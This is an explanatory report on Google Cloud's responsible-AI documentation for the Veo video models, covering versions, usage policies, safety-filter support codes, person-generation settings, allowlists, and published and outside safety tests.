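# Google Cloud's Responsible AI Documentation for the Veo Video Models

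## What the Veo documentation covers and which models it applies to

Veo is Google's family of models that generate short videos from text, images or video. Google offers it to businesses through its cloud computing division, Google Cloud. The service that provides it was called Vertex AI until April 2026 and is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, or Agent Platform for short. Customers send requests to Google's servers instead of running the model themselves, so Google can check and block both the requests and the resulting videos. Google Cloud explains on a handful of web pages for developers what it refuses, how people may appear in the videos, how it marks videos as AI-made and which uses it forbids. It edits these pages without a public list of changes, so any statement about their content needs the date of the copy it describes.

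The basic steps for using Veo have changed little since April 14, 2025, the date of an early copy of *Veo*, then Google Cloud's general page on the model. A customer first creates a project, the Google Cloud account unit that holds permissions and approvals, and turns on the API, which lets the customer's software communicate with Google's. The software then sends a request with a model name and a prompt (Google's sample prompt is "a cat reading a book"). Optional settings control the shape of the frame, the number of clips, what the model should avoid, and whether people may appear (the personGeneration setting). A video takes minutes to make, so the server's first reply contains only the name of a "long-running operation". The customer's software checks that operation repeatedly, every 15 seconds in Google's sample code, until it finishes. Each request produces one to four clips, which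 arrive in a storage location the customer chose or as raw data in the reply. Customers can also generate videos without writing code, through Google's web console.

Veo 2, the version available in April 2025, generated clips of five to eight seconds at 720p. Veo 3 added sound. Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*, in the copy dated December 6, 2026, lists clip lengths of four, six or eight seconds, resolutions up to 4K, and the same maximum of four clips per prompt as Veo 2.

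### The pages that carry the safety information

The main page, "Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Veo", is short in the copy of November 23, 2026. It opens with general advice on testing and good practice, then describes the safety filters, which are checks outside the video model that block a prompt, an input image or a finished video. Most of the rest is a table that matches the support codes in error messages to twelve categories of blocked content.

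The page does not cover SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. This omission is surprising because Google had used the watermark as a selling point. In *Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast are now generally available*, Jason Gelman, then a director of product management for Vertex AI, told business customers that it was in every frame (Gelman, 2025). The page also does not list forbidden uses, but links to Google's Acceptable Use Policy, Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and AI Principles. It names the filter categories but contains little about the rules behind them.

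Other pages cover the rest. The video overview, Google Cloud's *Generate videos with Agent Platform* (last updated September 2, 2026), has one short paragraph on safety, which ends with a link to the main page. The request-parameter reference lists the exact settings a request can include, such as personGeneration. Each generation of Veo has a model page with its identifiers, technical limits, launch stage and dates. A separate page covers Content Credentials, signed metadata that record how a media file was made. By contrast, the entire "Responsible AI" passage on the general page of April 2025 was three sentences about depicting people and the approval this could require.

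This is product documentation, which helps paying customers get their requests to work by explaining things like which values a setting accepts, what an error means and when a model will be withdrawn. A model card, by contrast, is a summary that a developer publishes with a model, usually covering its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A technical report covers the same ground at length and often describes how the developer built and trained the model. The main Veo page doesn't describe any tests or give figures for how often the filters miss a violent prompt or block a harmless one, so it is good evidence of what Google intends to block but weak evidence of how well the filters work.

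The page also isn't tied to one version of the model, as a model card normally is. In the November 2026 copy, Google refers only to "Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform", without a version number. The page therefore covers whichever versions the platform serves at a given time, which readers can identify from the model pages and their dates.

### Versions, launch stages and retirement

Google Cloud releases its models in stages. Preview means early access with limited support, and general availability (GA) means full commercial release. The preview terms on Google Cloud's *Veo 3* page (last updated August 28, 2026) let customers use the feature in production and pass the output to third parties, but customers accept that support may be limited and that later versions may not be compatible.

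The table lists general-release model IDs, except for Veo 3.1 Lite, whose only ID is still in preview. The other previews had separate IDs, most of them ending in "preview". The Veo 2 dates come from Google Cloud's *Veo 2* (last updated July 7, 2026), and the Veo 3.1 preview dates come from the June 12, 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*.

| Model | Model ID | Preview | General availability | Retirement |
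|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | `veo-2.0-generate-001` | no date listed | May 27, 2025 (text-to-video already GA by April 14, 2025) | June 30, 2026 |
| Veo 3 | `veo-3.0-generate-001` | May 20, 2025 | July 29, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
| Veo 3 Fast | `veo-3.0-fast-generate-001` | July 7, 2025 | July 29, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` | October 15, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | May 4, 2027 or later |
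| Veo 3.1 Fast | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` | October 15, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | May 4, 2027 or later |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | `veo-3.1-lite-generate-001` | April 2, 2026 | still in preview on December 6, 2026 | no date listed |

Google's pages give different release dates for Veo 2. On April 14, 2025, Google Cloud already listed text-to-video as generally available to all users and image-to-video to approved users. The release date on the model page is six weeks later, in May, and Google does not explain the gap. The April page is probably better evidence of when customers could use these features, since Google wrote it at the time. The May date may mark a later step in the release. The dates for the Veo 3 preview differ by less. It began on May 20, 2025 according to the model page and in June according to Gelman.

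Before Veo 2, Google offered the original Veo to Vertex AI customers in a private preview, as McKay reported in *Google Announces Veo and Imagen on Vertex AI*. The original model's IDs were still on the list of models that Google withdrew in spring 2026.

A feature can be at a different launch stage from its model. Veo 3.1 became generally available on November 17, 2025, but extending an existing video with it only entered preview on December 8, according to the release-notes feed for Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI* (2026). Veo 3.1 Lite, the cheapest model, is itself in preview. Its entry lists none of the security controls, such as data residency and encryption with the customer's own keys, that Google lists for the two larger 3.1 models. It is unclear whether Lite accepts images. The December 6 copy of the model page marks image input as "Not supported" for Lite but gives a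 20 MB limit on input images a few lines later. In the November 4 copy of Google Cloud's *Google models*, the description of Lite includes making videos from images.

Retirement is the most definite of these events. According to the May 1, 2026 copy of its model lifecycle page, Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, closes the old model to new users a month before that date, and then switches it off. Requests that still use the old ID typically get a 404 ("not found") error. Veo users had two such deadlines in 2026. Google told them on March 3 to stop using the preview IDs by April 2, and on March 24 to move from Veo 2 and Veo 3 to Veo 3.1 by June 30. Anyone who generates Veo videos on Google Cloud after that date is using a 3.1 model, so Google's documentation of the older versions is now only of historical interest.

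These notices and pages contain errors. In the March 3 notice, Google recommends replacing `veo-3.0-fast-generate-preview` with the same model. The error was still in the October 26, 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026), although the model pages list the correct replacement. On August 28, two months after Veo 3 became unavailable, Google Cloud still had a page describing it as "our latest line of video generation models". By November 4, that page's old address led to the general list of Google models, where the only Veo entries were 3.1, 3.1 Fast and 3.1 Lite.

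Google has changed the documentation without notice, for example by adding a retirement date for Veo 3.1. On May 1, 2026, the lifecycle table listed the model as "No retirement date announced". By December 6, the model page said "May 4, 2027 or later", which gives the earliest retirement date but lets Google keep the model running longer. The platform's release notes up to November 23 don't mention the change.

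### The change of name and the separate Gemini API

Google renamed Vertex AI on April 22, 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) for that date list the old and new names, including "Veo on Vertex AI", which became "Veo on Agent Platform", and Vertex AI Studio, which became Agent Studio. The platform also gained features. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* describes a product that includes the features of Vertex AI and adds tools for running and securing AI agents. For Veo, the change was mostly in names, and the Veo 3.1 model IDs did not change.

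The Veo documentation exists in two sets of pages, an older one under Vertex AI and a newer one under Agent Platform. In a banner on the Vertex AI copy of *Veo 2*, Google says it no longer updates the Vertex AI documentation and links to the Agent Platform version. A search engine may still lead to the old pages, and a developer who misses the banner could follow outdated instructions.

The Gemini API, Google's separate developer service for the same models, is another source of confusion. In a footnote on the Veo 3.1 page, Google Cloud notes that the Gemini API is "not a Google Cloud offering", has its own terms of service, and may keep models available after their retirement on Agent Platform. This did not happen with Veo 2 and Veo 3. In its Gemini API changelog, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced on June 26, Google set the same June 30 shutdown date and told developers to move to either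 the preview IDs of Veo 3.1 or the generally available 3.1 models on Agent Platform.

In June 2026 the Gemini API offered Veo 3.1 under preview IDs that Google Cloud had scheduled for removal on April 2. By contrast, the video model Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash is "Stable" in Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, a page for the Gemini API, but in preview in Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*. Launch stages and terms differ between the two services even for the same model, so a rule in the Gemini API documentation may not apply on Google Cloud.

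### Gemini Omni Flash beside Veo

Gemini Omni Flash is Google's newer line of video generators. It takes text, images and video as input and returns text as well as video, so a user can edit a clip by describing the change. It reached Agent Platform on June 30, 2026, according to GMI Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash and Nano Banana 2 Lite Just Changed Generative AI* (2026). Google removed Veo 2 and Veo 3 from the platform the same day. Version 1.1 followed in preview on August 27. Version 1.2 became generally available on November 5 and generates clips of up to 15 seconds, compared with eight seconds for Veo 3.1.

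Google Cloud's overview of September 2, 2026 covers Gemini Omni Flash and Veo together and links users of both to "Responsible AI for Veo". But that page doesn't mention Omni, even in the copy from late November. Google wrote it around Veo's own request settings and error messages, whereas Omni takes requests through a different interface, the Interactions API. The general advice and linked policies can plausibly cover both models, but it is unclear from the link whether Omni users would see the same support codes or could set personGeneration at all.

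The newest entries show the same divide. Through November 23, 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no new Veo model since Veo 3.1 Lite in April, but they do list one new safety feature. Since November 11, a company that resells Veo or builds an app on it can attach an anonymized identifier for each end user to its requests. Google can then trace a policy violation to one person, which makes Google less likely to act against the company's whole project. The entry covers Veo requests and two of the request types for Gemini models, but not the Interactions API, and therefore not Omni.

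## What is prohibited and how the safety filters enforce it

Google intends Veo's safety filters to uphold the three documents linked on the main Veo page: the Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and Google's AI Principles. The two policies contain prohibitions that bind customers, while the principles mostly describe Google's own aims.

### The three policies

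The Acceptable Use Policy applies to every Google Cloud service, including video generation. In the October 2026 copy, Google Cloud forbids illegal activity (including child sexual exploitation and terrorism), fraud, defamation, intellectual property infringement, non-consensual explicit imagery and the distribution of hoaxes. These prohibitions were the same in the February 9, 2026 version, and Google Cloud later added a paragraph about AI agents. Google can suspend or end a customer's service if the customer breaks the policy.

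Customers also may not test a service to find its limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade its filtering, unless their contract expressly permits it. This affects anyone who wants to measure how well the filters work. On the Veo page, however, Google tells developers they need to understand how to test its models. Google probably means that customers should test their own applications, but it doesn't explain on either page where permitted testing ends and forbidden testing begins.

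Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is more specific. The copy of August 2026 still has a modification date of December 17, 2024. The prohibitions that matter most for video are:

- content that relates to child sexual abuse, or that facilitates violent extremism, self-harm or non-consensual intimate imagery
- violations of privacy or intellectual property, such as using a person's biometric data without legally required consent
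- content that facilitates hate speech, harassment or violence, and sexually explicit content
- impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive
- misleading claims about government, democratic processes or harmful health practices, in order to deceive
- passing off AI output as purely human work, in order to deceive
- getting around safety filters

Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the update as a simplification that added no new rules and didn't change enforcement. The policy ends with exceptions that Google "may" make for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

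Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google commits to human oversight, testing and respect for intellectual property, and to deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The principles don't list banned content, so a developer can't use them to predict whether a prompt will pass the safety filters.

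The filter categories don't match the policies exactly. The Prohibited Use Policy bans sexually explicit content, but the filter category is the wider "Sexual or suggestive content". Vulgarity has its own category, though none of the three documents mentions it. No category covers deceptive impersonation, false claims about elections or hiding a clip's AI origin, perhaps because these depend on what someone does with the clip afterwards. A customer can therefore have a request blocked without breaking a rule, and can still use a clip that passed every filter in a way the policies prohibit.

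A museum might want a realistic battle scene for an exhibition. Google could allow this as an educational exception, but the filter for violent content may still block the request. The Veo page has no procedure for claiming an exception. It only has information on allowlists for depicting children and prominent people, and on how to send feedback about a mistaken block.

### Customer responsibility, indemnity and abuse monitoring

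The Acceptable Use Policy also prohibits customers from letting third parties or end users break the rules. A company that builds a video app on Veo is therefore responsible for what its users request.

In return, Google Cloud offers customers who follow responsible AI practices an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims against them. It applies to claims that a customer's output, or Google's training data, infringes someone else's intellectual property. A defamation claim over a video would fall outside that description. Google Cloud had added Veo to the list of covered services by December 10, 2024, and Veo was still there when the list was updated on April 22, 2026. The list covers only generally available versions, which excludes Veo 3.1 Lite while it remains in preview.

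Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a library of contract wording, reproduces part of Google's terms, including further conditions on the indemnity. The indemnity excludes output that a customer keeps using after receiving notice of an infringement claim, and trademark claims that arise from using the output in trade. It applies only to paid use, not to free-tier use or credits. This secondary copy may differ from the current terms.

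Preview models have stricter default terms. The archived September 18 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) prohibits customers from using these products commercially or showing the output to third parties unless Google permits it in writing. Google can give that permission in its documentation, as it did on the Veo 3 page.

Besides blocking individual requests, Google monitors for abuse. According to the November 23, 2026 copy of Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page, automated classifiers look for suspicious activity. If they find something that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts, store them for up to 90 days and have authorized employees read them. It may then contact the customer and, if the problem is serious or continues, suspend or end access. Customers with a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt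 from this prompt logging by default.

The monitoring almost certainly applies to Veo, although the page doesn't name it. The process covers "Google's Generative AI Services", and the only Google model under separate rules is a version of Gemini. The new end-user identifier for Veo requests also suggests that Veo is covered. It is less clear what Google keeps from a flagged Veo request, because the description of this process mentions logging prompts but not input images or finished videos.

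### How a request passes through the filters

A request goes through the following steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt, sometimes with an image or video. Google checks these inputs against the filters. If they fail, the customer gets an error message, which may include a support code.
2. If the inputs pass, Veo generates the clips.
3. Google checks the finished clips and withholds any that fail.
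4. The customer receives the remaining clips. If there are fewer than the customer requested, a filter has blocked some of the output.

*VideoGenerationModelParams*, Google Cloud's list of request settings (May 2026 copy), explains that Google rewrites each prompt by default to improve the result. Google doesn't explain whether the filters check the customer's wording, the rewritten prompt or both. The videos also include sound by default, but none of the filter descriptions mentions speech or other audio.

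The output needs to be checked because a harmless request can produce a harmful video. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a request for a video of a civil conflict, for which the model could produce extreme gore. Harmless words can also become harmful when combined with a video, such as "image of a pig" used as a caption for a video of someone from a marginalized group. During development, Google used a classifier that examined caption and video together to catch such cases. It is unclear whether the filters on Google Cloud work the same way.

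The reply has three relevant fields, which Google defines in Google Cloud's *GenerateVideoResponse* (October 2026 copy). The field `generatedSamples` holds the clips. The other two begin with "rai", for responsible AI: `raiMediaFilteredCount` is a whole number that shows whether filters removed any videos, and `raiMediaFilteredReasons` is a list of the reasons. Suppose a customer requests four clips by setting `sampleCount` to 4, and a filter blocks one for violence. In simplified form, the reply would look something like this:

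```
"generatedSamples": [clip 1, clip 2, clip 3],
"raiMediaFilteredCount": 1,
"raiMediaFilteredReasons": ["... Support codes: 56562880"]
```

The code 56562880 belongs to the "Violence" category. The customer learns the general reason for the block, but not which moment in the clip caused it or how close the clip came to passing. The customer's software also needs to check the count of filtered videos, since a partly successful request may not produce an error.

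Google's sample error message has the code 15236754, which stands for "Celebrity". According to the message, the problem was in an input image. The developer can tell from this that a filter found a prominent person in the image, and that rewording the prompt probably won't help.

### The support codes and how they changed

Each support code has eight digits. Some copies of the page run several codes together, so "5806121417301594" is 58061214 followed by 17301594. The table below separates them. It combines the copies that Google Cloud last updated on August 27, 2025, and on February 13, June 8 and November 23, 2026. The June and November tables are identical.

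| Category | Codes in June and November 2026 | Change since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 58061214, 17301594 | none |
| Celebrity | 29310472, 15236754 | none |
| Video safety violation | 64151117, 42237218 | none |
| Dangerous content | 62263041 | none |
| Hate | 57734940, 22137204 | none |
| Other | 74803281, 29578790, 42876398 | none |
| Personal information | no longer listed | 92201652 gone by February 2026 |
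| Prohibited content | 89371032, 49114662, 63429089, 72817394, 60599140 | 63429089 added by February 2026, 60599140 by June |
| Third-party content | 35561574, 35561575 | new by February 2026 |
| Sexual | 90789179, 43188360 | 63429089 gone by February 2026 |
| Toxic | 78610348 | none |
| Violence | 61493863, 56562880 | none |
| Vulgar | 32635315 | none |

The most important change concerns code 63429089. In August 2025 it meant sexual content. By February 2026 Google listed it under "Prohibited content", which it described as content related to child safety. By June, Google had widened that description to "child safety or other sensitive content" and added code 60599140. A company that checks an error from August 2025 against the February table could mistake an ordinary block for sexual content for a child-safety incident. With the current table, it can't tell from the code alone whether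 a block was related to child safety.

"Personal information" had covered details such as credit card numbers and home addresses in a prompt. Google may have removed that filter, moved those checks to another category or stopped listing the code. The table is a key to error messages, so a change in it doesn't prove that the filters changed. Google may also have been filtering third-party content before it listed that category.

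The same code can mean something different in another Google product. In an undated copy of Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the equivalent page for Google's image generator, 64151117 means "Celebrity or child" rather than a general video violation, though 63429089 is under "Sexual" for both products. The Imagen table also shows whether each code comes from a prompt or an output image, which the Veo table does not. Developers can't safely apply that information to Veo, because 15236754 marks an output image for Imagen but refers to an input image in the sample Veo message.

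### Filter settings and billing

None of the 16 request settings in the May 2026 reference makes the safety filters stricter or looser. The closest is personGeneration. Another setting lists things to avoid, but Google's examples for it, such as "low quality", concern appearance rather than safety. However, the November 2026 copy of the Veo page suggests that customers can adjust the filters, because it says the codes a customer sees depend on "the safety filters that you configure".

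Imagen does have adjustable filters. Its `safetySetting` controls how aggressively Google filters sensitive images, and other settings give customers more detailed reasons for filtering or scores for categories such as violence. The Imagen page has almost the same sentence about filters "you configure" as the Veo page, but the August 2025 version of the Veo page did not include it. Google may have copied the wording from Imagen without adapting it.

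Billing for blocked requests is also unclear. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked whether Google charges for a request when it blocks the prompt, the finished video or only part of the output. The customer also asked which HTTP status code (the number showing whether a web request succeeded) each case returns. The customer noted that the safety page answers neither question, and the post had no reply in the March 2026 copy. For Imagen, a sample message says customers won't be charged for blocked images, and a blocked input returns error 400. The Veo safety page has no equivalent promise, so the same rules may not apply.

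### Google's safety tests

Google has mostly described the results of its safety tests without giving rates. For the Veo 2 technical report, Google tested text prompts with a dataset designed to provoke violations, and image inputs with more exploratory attacks. It found "low violation rates across all categories" with filters on both inputs and outputs. The *Veo 2 Model Card*, published on April 11, 2025, repeats the finding. Neither document gives the number of prompts or defines "low".

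Google's description of its Veo 3 tests is less reassuring. Google used large sets of adversarial text and image prompts, found "areas of content policy violations and potential abuse", and fixed "specific issues" before launch, but it no longer describes the violation rates as low. Veo 3 didn't necessarily perform worse, because the tests had changed and Google published no figures for either model.

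The role of outside testers is also less clear for Veo 3. Google paid independent groups to examine Veo 2 before its general release. The Veo 3 report mentions four forms of evaluation but lists only three, omitting external evaluation. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card*, published on May 23, 2025, does mention external teams among those who tried to provoke failures.

Google also tested what the model could do, separately from the filters. It found that Veo 3 could turn images into "quite good" deepfakes, though worse than those from specialized tools, and that the model had little ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. To check for bias, Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and found that the people in them appeared to skew toward lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race. Safety filters that block individual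 clips can't correct this pattern, because each clip may be harmless on its own.

Google provides less detail for the newest model. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1 and refers readers to the Veo 3 card for its testing approach. Google ran at least some of the earlier tests with "the recommended safety filters in place", so the results may not apply to Google Cloud if its filters are different.

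### Outside tests of what Veo blocks

The clearest outside test is *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, a report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL analysts tried 50 hateful or extremist text prompts on four video generators between August 11 and October 6, 2025. Veo 3 refused 10 (20%), OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30, Hedra's Character-3 refused 2, and the older Sora 1 refused none. Veo 3 made a video based on the conspiracy theory that Jews control the weather, but refused a prompt that referred to the Sandy Hook school shooting.

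ADL tested Veo 3 in Google's Gemini app, where the filters may differ from those on Google Cloud. It counted only refusals, and some of the other 40 videos may have been less harmful than the requests because they varied in how closely they followed the prompts. Even so, a 20% refusal rate for prompts that ADL wrote to be hateful is hard to reconcile with strong filtering of hate, at least in that app. Neither ADL's article nor its October 24 press release, *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025), includes a response from Google. The news agency JNS asked the companies for comment for its article *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says*.

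Another test, *AssurAI* (2025), used Google Cloud's model ID for Veo 2. Its Korean dataset of prompts covers 35 kinds of risk and includes 430 prompts for video. Safety mechanisms blocked 15.8% of the video requests. The AI model GPT-5-mini then rated one frame from each finished video from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). About 53% of the cases scored 4 or 5, and about 12% scored 1 or 2. The published shares, including blocked requests, add up to only 95.6%.

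The low blocking rate may not be a failure, since the dataset also includes neutral scenarios. Average scores ranged from 1.88 to 4.11 depending on the form of the prompt, but the weakest results came from groups of fewer than 20 videos. A single frame can't show what happens over time or what people say, and no human checked the AI's ratings. The paper describes this part of the work as exploratory.

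In July 2025, Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* documented racist videos on TikTok, some with a "Veo" label in the corner. This is evidence that the filters missed some content. However, the number of similar requests Google blocked is unknown, and some of the unlabeled clips may have come from other generators.

Filters can also block harmless requests. In *RoboTrustBench* (2026), researchers asked Veo 3.1 Fast to animate pictures of robot arms carrying out instructions. Content restrictions stopped three of the requests, which the researchers left out of their evaluation. The one error message the paper reproduces refers to "third-party content". The researchers ran the test in April and May 2026 with a preview ID, so they probably used the Gemini API instead of Google Cloud. None of these tests measures how often Veo blocks harmless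 requests on Google Cloud.

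## Controls on depicting adults, children and celebrities

Three controls determine who can appear in a Veo video. The customer chooses the personGeneration setting in each request. Google decides whether the customer's project is on an allowlist of projects approved to use a restricted feature. A safety filter then assesses how old or famous the people in the request look. Developers often confuse these controls, for example by asking Google to turn on a setting they can choose themselves.

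### The personGeneration setting

In the May 3, 2026 copy of its list of request settings, Google Cloud gives personGeneration three values:

- `dont_allow` prevents videos with people.
- `allow_adult` allows people who appear to be adults. This is the default.
- `allowAll`, which Google spells `allow_all` elsewhere, allows people of all ages.

The setting goes by "age appearance", not real age, so a 22-year-old with a young face could fail under `allow_adult` and a mature-looking teenager could pass. Google doesn't specify the age at which adulthood begins. It is also unclear how much of a person counts. In 2025 Google described the strictest value as excluding "people or faces", but the 2026 description mentions only people, so a painted portrait on a wall may or may not be allowed.

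### Why "allow_all" is not enough for children

According to the November 23, 2026 copy of the main Veo page, the Child filter rejects any request to depict children unless the customer uses the `allow_all` value and is on the allowlist.

| personGeneration | Project on the allowlist | Can the video show a child? |
|---|---|---|
| `allow_all` | Yes | Yes, unless another filter blocks it |
| `allow_all` | No | No |
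| `allow_adult`, or no value | Yes | No |
| `allow_adult`, or no value | No | No |
| `dont_allow` | Yes or no | No, and no adults either |

If the setting alone were enough, any customer could remove the restriction by changing one word in a request. With the allowlist, Google must also approve the project. Once a project is approved, the customer can still use the setting to allow children in one request and keep the adults-only default for the rest.

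Neither the error message nor the support code shows which condition failed. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a thread on a Google forum, a customer quotes a message that attributes the block to "your current safety settings for person/face generation". Another user in the thread had allowed all ages and still got the message, which fits the written rule if the project wasn't on the allowlist.

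Google explains little about how to join the allowlist. In the June 23, 2026 copy of the older Vertex AI overview, Google told customers who needed approval to contact their account representative. That advice is missing from the rewritten overview of September 2, and the main Veo page gives no application form, criteria or waiting time. Small customers may not have a representative. The customer who started the forum thread was on the free support tier, which doesn't accept technical tickets, and said Gemini customer support couldn't change the policy either. Nobody from Google replied in the thread.

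### The Celebrity category

Google probably means that its Celebrity filter blocks photorealistic videos of prominent people unless it has approved the project, but the description is badly worded. It says the filter rejects requests to show a prominent person photorealistically "or if the project isn't on the allowlist", which literally means that Google rejects every request from a project that isn't on the list. The copy of August 28, 2025 had the same wording and already listed both allowlist conditions.

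The Celebrity category covers only photorealistic depictions, so a cartoon of a president falls outside it as written. The Child category is broader in this respect because it covers "content depicting children", which includes cartoons. The Celebrity rule doesn't mention personGeneration, so no value of that setting should lift a Celebrity block.

Google doesn't define "prominent". A film star clearly qualifies, but a city councillor, a company founder or someone with a large online following might not. Private people fall outside the category. The Prohibited Use Policy still protects their privacy, but no dedicated filter enforces that rule, so the customer is responsible for following it.

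### From Veo 2 to Veo 3.1

Google loosened its restrictions on images early but was slow to document the value that allows people of all ages. On April 14, 2025, Google Cloud let only approved customers make Veo 2 videos from an image, whatever the image showed. The documentation page listed two values for `personGeneration`: `allow_adult`, the default, and `disallow`. It also warned that a project might need approval "for person or child generation", which suggests that some requests for adults needed approval too. The page listed no value that customers approved to depict children could use to request such videos.

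By May 21, 2025, the day after Veo 3 entered preview, Google Cloud had removed the table that limited image-to-video to approved users. The two values, the warning about approval and the "GA allowlist" label beside the Veo 2 model ID remained. By August, the label was gone from another Veo instruction page.

The safety page of August 28, 2025 required `allow_all` for depicting children, but on December 5, 2025, Google's Chinese guide to making videos from text, *使用 Veo on Vertex AI 根据文本提示生成视频*, still listed only `allow_adult` and `disallow` for Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3.1. Translations can lag behind the English pages, so Google may have corrected the English guide earlier. The request reference listed all three values by May 2026. The rule for children didn't change between August 2025 and November 2026, a period that includes the launch of Veo 3.1.

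### Inconsistent spellings

Google spells two of the three values in more than one way. The August 8, 2025 copy of Google's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* uses `dont_allow` in its Python sample and `disallow` in its instructions for sending a request directly. The value that allows people of all ages is `allowAll` in the May 2026 reference and `allow_all` on the November 2026 safety page. The setting's name also varies (`person_generation` in Python), but that follows each programming language's naming conventions.

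Developers won't easily find an authoritative spelling for these values. By October 16, 2026, the address of the old Veo reference led to a general page, where Google directs Veo users to the list with `allowAll`. In Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a code library, the equivalent values for image models are `ALLOW_ALL`, `ALLOW_ADULT` and `ALLOW_NONE`, so copying code from an image project would introduce a third spelling of the value that allows no people.

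These differences matter because Google doesn't explain how the server handles an unrecognized value. If the server returns an error, the developer can correct the spelling. If it uses the default instead, a developer who tried to exclude people would get adults, and an allowlisted developer who tried to include children would get a Child block. Google may also accept both spellings. `allow_all` is the better first guess because it matches the pattern of `allow_adult` and appears in the Child rule. To check the strictest value, a developer could request a video of a busy street and see whether it contains people.

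### The Gemini API and its regional limits

The Gemini API has its own rules for the same setting, and they depend on the Veo version, the location and whether the request includes an image. The table shows the values from the July 15, 2026 copy of Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*. The last column applies to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa.

| Version and input | General rule | Rule in the listed regions |
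|---|---|---|
| Veo 2, text | `allow_all`, `allow_adult` or `dont_allow` | `dont_allow` (default) or `allow_adult` |
| Veo 2, image | `allow_adult` or `dont_allow` | `dont_allow` (default) or `allow_adult` |
| Veo 3 and 3.1, text | `allow_all` only | `allow_adult` only |
| Veo 3 and 3.1, image | `allow_adult` only | `allow_adult` only |

The general and regional rules for text requests to Veo 3 and 3.1 contradict each other. A developer in Paris must use `allow_all` under the general rule but `allow_adult` under the regional one.

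A developer in Sweden ran into this problem in July 2026. According to the post *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation*, the Gemini API rejected `allow_adult` as "currently not supported". Google staff replied that no allowlist was required. For text requests, they advised leaving the setting out or using `allow_all`, which the regional rule excludes. Leaving it out avoids an explicit conflict, but Google doesn't say which ages Veo 3.1 then allows in Sweden. Another developer in Sweden asked for `allow_adult` on the Gemini API in a post with the same title, and staff treated it as a question about Vertex AI.

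The contradiction is at least a year old. In the July 18, 2025 copy of Google's *Generate video using Veo*, `allow_all` was the only value for Veo 3, but Google didn't allow it in the same regions. Google later replaced that ban with a rule that only `allow_adult` is valid there. In March 2026, Google's Indonesian guide, *Membuat video dengan Veo 3.1 di Gemini API*, applied this rule to "Veo 3", and by July the English guide named Veo 3.1 as well.

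Users had also run into regional limits with Veo 2. In the forum thread *Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*, one user reported that Veo 2 had begun to accept pictures of people, except children. Another user tried it in Spain through Google AI Studio, the web tool for the Gemini API, and got a message that images containing humans weren't permitted in that country.

Google gives no reason for the regional limits and doesn't say whether "location" refers to the developer, the server or the end user. Google Cloud's description of `personGeneration` has no regional exceptions, so the Gemini API's limits may not apply there. Google Cloud customers must be on the allowlist to generate videos of children, whereas the Gemini API guide of July 2025 describes `allow_all` as including children, mentions no allowlist and has a sample video of a young girl holding a puppy.

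### Cases that developers have reported

The following cases come from posts on Google's developer forum. Each is one customer's account, usually without the blocked image, so readers can't check whether the filter made a mistake. People also have little reason to post when a request succeeds. Most replies from Google staff refer the customer to a sales representative or the Google Cloud forum, because this forum is mainly for the Gemini API.

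#### An adult's childhood photograph

*Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* is a thread about a documentary company that wanted to animate childhood photographs of women who are now mothers and grandmothers. The videos would show the girls sitting in an interview chair, listening to questions, and nodding or smiling a little. The company said every woman had signed a release, but Veo returned a Child code. The thread has no reply from Google.

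The Child rule applies because the setting depends on apparent age and the photographs show children. The documentation doesn't address whether a release from the subject, now an adult, would help the company join the allowlist. The women can consent for themselves, and the planned movements are harmless. But the filter can't check a release, and someone who had photographed a neighbor's daughter would send a similar file. A person reviewing the project could tell these cases apart, so blocking by default is reasonable only if customers can get a review.

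#### A stylized animated child

In *Request allowlist access for Veo person generation (minors)*, a developer making an animated short reported a Child block on a fictional character in a clay-like 3D style, even though they had already chosen "Allow (All ages)" in Vertex AI Studio, Google's web console. Staff referred the developer elsewhere.

As written, the rule covers this character, because Google limits the Celebrity category to photorealistic content but not the Child category. The setting met the first condition, but the project probably failed the second. Google doesn't say whether it is more lenient about drawn children when it reviews projects for the allowlist. A broad rule has some justification, because animation can also sexualize children and a drawing can be based on a real child. But Google has separate filters for sexual content and child safety, and blocking all child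 characters also blocks ordinary family films.

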